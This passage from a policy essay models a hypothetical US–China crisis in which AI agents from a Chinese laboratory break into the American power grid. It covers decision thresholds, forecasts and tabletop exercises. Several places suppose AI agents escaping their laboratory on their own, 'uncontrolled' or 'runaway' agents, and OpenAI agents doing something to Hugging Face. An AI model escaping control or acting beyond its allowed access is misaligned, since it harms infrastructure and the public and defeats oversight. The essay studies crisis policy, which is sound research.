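| Attack the laboratory's computers | 20 | 60 |

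If *g* is the probability that Beijing ordered the break-in, the president loses 40*g* on average by asking privately and 20*g* + 60(1 − *g*) by attacking. Attacking is better only if *g* is above 0.75, so he should ask at 60 percent and attack at 90 percent. If the probability is 60 percent but he believes it is 90 percent and attacks, his average loss is 36 instead of 24, and there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing did not order the break-in.

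Knowing for certain would reduce his average loss to 12, so he should be willing to accept up to 12 points of extra damage to the grid while he waits for the answer.

### Five forecasts

Five claims from the debate over Allison's models yield forecasts about a crisis between states over AI. The last column gives an observation that would count against each one.

| Claim | Condition it needs | Forecast | Evidence against it |
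|---|---|---|---|
| Trained routines shape how an order is carried out | Crews have practised a procedure and have no time to write another | Crews disconnect the blocks of equipment they have practised disconnecting, even if the order was narrower | Crews carry out a narrow shutdown that nobody had rehearsed |
| An attentive leader with a free choice of allies need not bargain | The president follows the issue closely, and officials' friends outside the executive branch cannot punish him | He chooses the policy he argued for, even if most advisers object | Papers showing that he gave up his preferred option to keep an agency's support |
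| Agencies differ most in the information they bring | Specialized agencies can speak to the president without fear | Defence officials discuss China's capabilities; diplomats discuss its intentions and express more doubt | Transcripts in which both discuss the same things |
| The first list of options depends on who drafts it | One office writes the list, and nobody has time to add to it | The Pentagon's list centres on counterattacks, the Energy Department's on ways to disconnect | Two offices working separately produce the same list |
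| Overconfident reports raise the risk of conflict | The president believes the report, and it moves him past the point where he would attack | An attack on the laboratory is likelier after a report of 90 percent than after one of 60 | Leaders who receive overconfident reports attack no more often than others |

The forecast about routines is the most specific. Players in all four RAND sessions asked whether they could shut down particular systems instead of everything, and they doubted that the country could manage a wide shutdown. An order to disconnect only the infected equipment could therefore meet the same problem as ExCom's proposal for a surgical air strike, because the organization responsible may have planned only for a larger operation. An analyst could check this beforehand by reading the power company's emergency procedures to find the smallest block that its crews have practised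 disconnecting.

Reporting rules are less useful for forecasting. American reliability standards require grid operators to report a serious cyber incident within an hour, but the hour starts when the operator decides that the incident is reportable. That decision could take days, and the rule helps predict only how soon afterward the federal government will be told.

The claim about bargaining covers only people whom the president can dismiss. He cannot dismiss the head of a power company or an AI developer, and he needs their evidence within 48 hours. In the override game, *c* might be close to zero for a cabinet secretary and high for a company. We should then expect him to give orders to his cabinet and make deals with firms, such as promising a developer protection from lawsuits in return for its records. AI companies are also building support in Congress, as agencies do. Ya Libnan's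 *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reposts an Axios story, describes executives rehearsing for a catastrophic incident and hurrying to educate lawmakers before it happens.

Schub's evidence on information comes from the State and Defense departments, but the grid case raises a question that belongs to neither department. Someone must determine whether anyone intended what happened, and that requires people who can analyze the agents and read their instructions. The RAND players wanted such people on call but could not say whether the government should employ them or borrow them from AI companies. The claim does not predict what those experts would emphasize.

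An AI adviser could also change the balance between agencies. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) expect the richest agencies to build the best systems. This would give the Pentagon more weight if its system and another agency's recommended different actions.

The claim about drafting is the easiest to test, because researchers can vary the list of options in an exercise. Each group of RAND's players started from a list that its fictional staff had prepared. Researchers could give half the groups a list from Pentagon planners and the other half one from the Energy Department. The effect may be smaller in a real crisis if the president adds his own ideas, as ExCom did in 1962, though he would have far less time than Kennedy had.

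Overconfidence is dangerous only near the threshold. A report that wrongly raised *g* from 20 to 50 percent would change nothing, because the president would ask privately in either case. Beijing could also partly correct an overconfident report. The president would learn very little from a simple denial, since he would expect one whether or not China was responsible. An offer to let American engineers inspect the laboratory's records would be better evidence. Suppose Beijing would make this offer 10 percent of the time if it had ordered the break-in and 50 percent of the time if not. A president who believed the 90 percent report would then lower his estimate to 64 percent and hold off.

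### What may differ from 1962

Kennedy's navy had a manual for blockades, but the RAND players thought that the United States had neither a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down nor the means to carry one out. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that written plans are not enough, and that agencies also need realistic exercises to expose their blind spots.

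Tested checks can expose a false alarm quickly. In 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters of the American air defence command, and aircraft took off to meet an attack that did not exist. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. The claim about routines is much weaker without tested procedures, because there may be no routine to predict from. The more likely danger is that officials borrow a routine made for something else, as the Australian staff did with OpenAI's email.

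In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it was easy to tell who was responsible because photographs showed Soviet missiles, and people argued about why they were there. In the games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China combined disinformation, hacking and physical attacks. Players took much longer to work out who was responsible, and they struggled to reach a decision in time for it to be useful.

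A government may also have to persuade its own public that no rival is involved. After outages in November 2026, Washington insisted that no foreign government was behind them, according to *Part 2* in AND Magazine, an opinion newsletter. It reports that a senator called for an independent investigation of one incident in which flights were halted.

The government also owned the U-2s and employed the analysts who read the photographs. In AI the best-informed people work for companies, and a speaker in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* calls it a challenge that government is not developing the technology. The companies can also be slow to find things out. OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. In the grid case, the president might therefore ask everyone who could know and still get no answer in time.

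The last difference is that perhaps nobody intended the act. This was partly true in 1962, when the U-2 strayed over Soviet territory, but everyone understood that a pilot could get lost. People seem less forgiving of machines. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. They also cite Robert Jervis's argument that people see others' actions as more coordinated and intentional than they are. If advisers think this way, a runaway agent from a Chinese laboratory would look to them like a Chinese attack, and their estimate of *g* would be too high even before anyone exaggerated.

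### What crisis exercises have found

Carnegie's 2024 exercise asked technology and regional experts how AI would affect American decisions if China blockaded Taiwan. It gave them an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military actions and predict their consequences. The experts wanted to know how it reached its recommendations before they trusted it. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow decisions down and could either break up groupthink or make it worse. One expert compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there. The exercise was a single workshop, and it treated AI mainly as a source of advice rather than as the suspected cause of the crisis.

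*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the Intelligence Rising games, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies in a race to build very powerful AI. Cyber-espionage was widespread in the games, governments reacted slowly, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

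The finding about slow governments is weaker than it looks. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the finding comes to some extent from the rules. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players already worked on AI or were training to.

A more recent set of simulated crises resembles the grid case in one important way. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions for European officials in which criminals used a model that the players' own government had funded. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. Acting against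 the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, so government funding is another way for a firm to raise *c*.

In July 2026, members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In October, the organizers of another Taiwan exercise warned of attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taipei without starting an open war (DiMolfetta 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a one-day exercise in spring 2025, and CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents its findings as preliminary.

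Not every AI exercise involves an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used the accidental release of an AI-designed virus as its scenario. The table compares six sets of exercises.

| Exercise | Sessions | Players | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chivvis and Kavanagh | 1 | Technology and regional experts, number not stated | Chinese blockade of Taiwan |
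| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 43 | Usually 8 to 12 in a game, from companies, universities and think tanks | Race to very powerful AI |
| Smith and colleagues | 4 | 50, of whom 17 were current or former officials and their staff | Unattributed cyberattack, later traced to uncontrolled agents |
| RAND, Societal Warfare | 7 | Former federal officials and others | Chinese campaign that exploits distrust of AI |
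| Shenk and colleagues | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and experts | Accidental release of an AI-designed virus |
| Shamir and colleagues | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | Criminal misuse of a state-backed model |

### Why exercises give no frequencies

An exercise can reveal a mechanism that nobody had written down, such as the embarrassment of acting against a company that the state has funded. It cannot show how often the mechanism operates in real crises. Nor can it show how likely a crisis is, because the designers start the crisis themselves. They also choose the players, who lose nothing by making bad decisions.

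The sample is also small. Players argued about who was responsible in all four RAND sessions, but that would happen about one time in twenty even if only 47 percent of such groups argued about it. The sessions were not exact repetitions, because the researchers made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between them.

More game sessions would help with some questions. Suppose a Pentagon list of options raises the share of groups that choose to attack from 30 to 60 percent. Researchers would need about 40 groups with each list to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At two hours a group, that is 160 hours of play, less than the facilitators of Intelligence Rising have already spent. RAND has run many games on related subjects, but the 26 in its *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* were spread across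 five scenarios. The results of a larger study would still describe groups of players, and researchers would have to argue that presidents behave like them.

Forecasting tournaments instead estimate the probability of events. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked 67 forecasters how likely an event much like the grid case was in any G20 country before July 2026. The answers to such a question give a probability that others can score, but they don't describe what the government would do next.

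### Forecasting with one actor per state

Many analysts would leave government agencies out of the model. In his 1995 article, James Fearon treated each state as a single actor because he wanted to explain why rational leaders fight wars that harm both sides. Zagare also explains the missile crisis without referring to what happened inside either government. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this kind of reasoning to AI and predict that rivals would sabotage a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance.

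*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) cites Allison and Zelikow for the point that bureaucratic processes constrain diplomacy, so no single decision maker with fixed goals is in charge. The paper is about evaluating AI systems that governments use in foreign policy, and it does not test whether forecasts are worse when they assume such a decision maker.

The simpler assumption is easier to defend than Allison's readers might expect. Suppose that the president attacks the laboratory 40 percent of the time if the Pentagon drafts his options and 10 percent of the time if the Energy Department does, and that each is equally likely to draft them. An analyst who ignores the drafting and always forecasts 25 percent has an average squared error of 0.1875. An analyst who knows which office drafted the options, and forecasts 40 or 10 percent accordingly, has an average squared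 error of 0.165, only 12 percent lower. If she has to guess the office and guesses wrong, her average squared error is 0.255. She has to guess correctly more than three times in four to beat the analyst who ignores the drafting. An outsider in Beijing, or a journalist in Washington, could rarely identify the office that reliably during the 48 hours.

A single-actor model is less able to explain where the president's beliefs come from. The calculation with losses treats the United States as one decision maker and gives a definite answer once *g* is known. But the choice between asking and attacking depended on whether an analyst reported 60 or 90 percent, and a single-actor model has to take that number as given. The problem on the Chinese side is different. Zagare's game begins when a Challenger demands a change, and if the agents escaped from the laboratory by themselves, nobody in Beijing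 has demanded anything.
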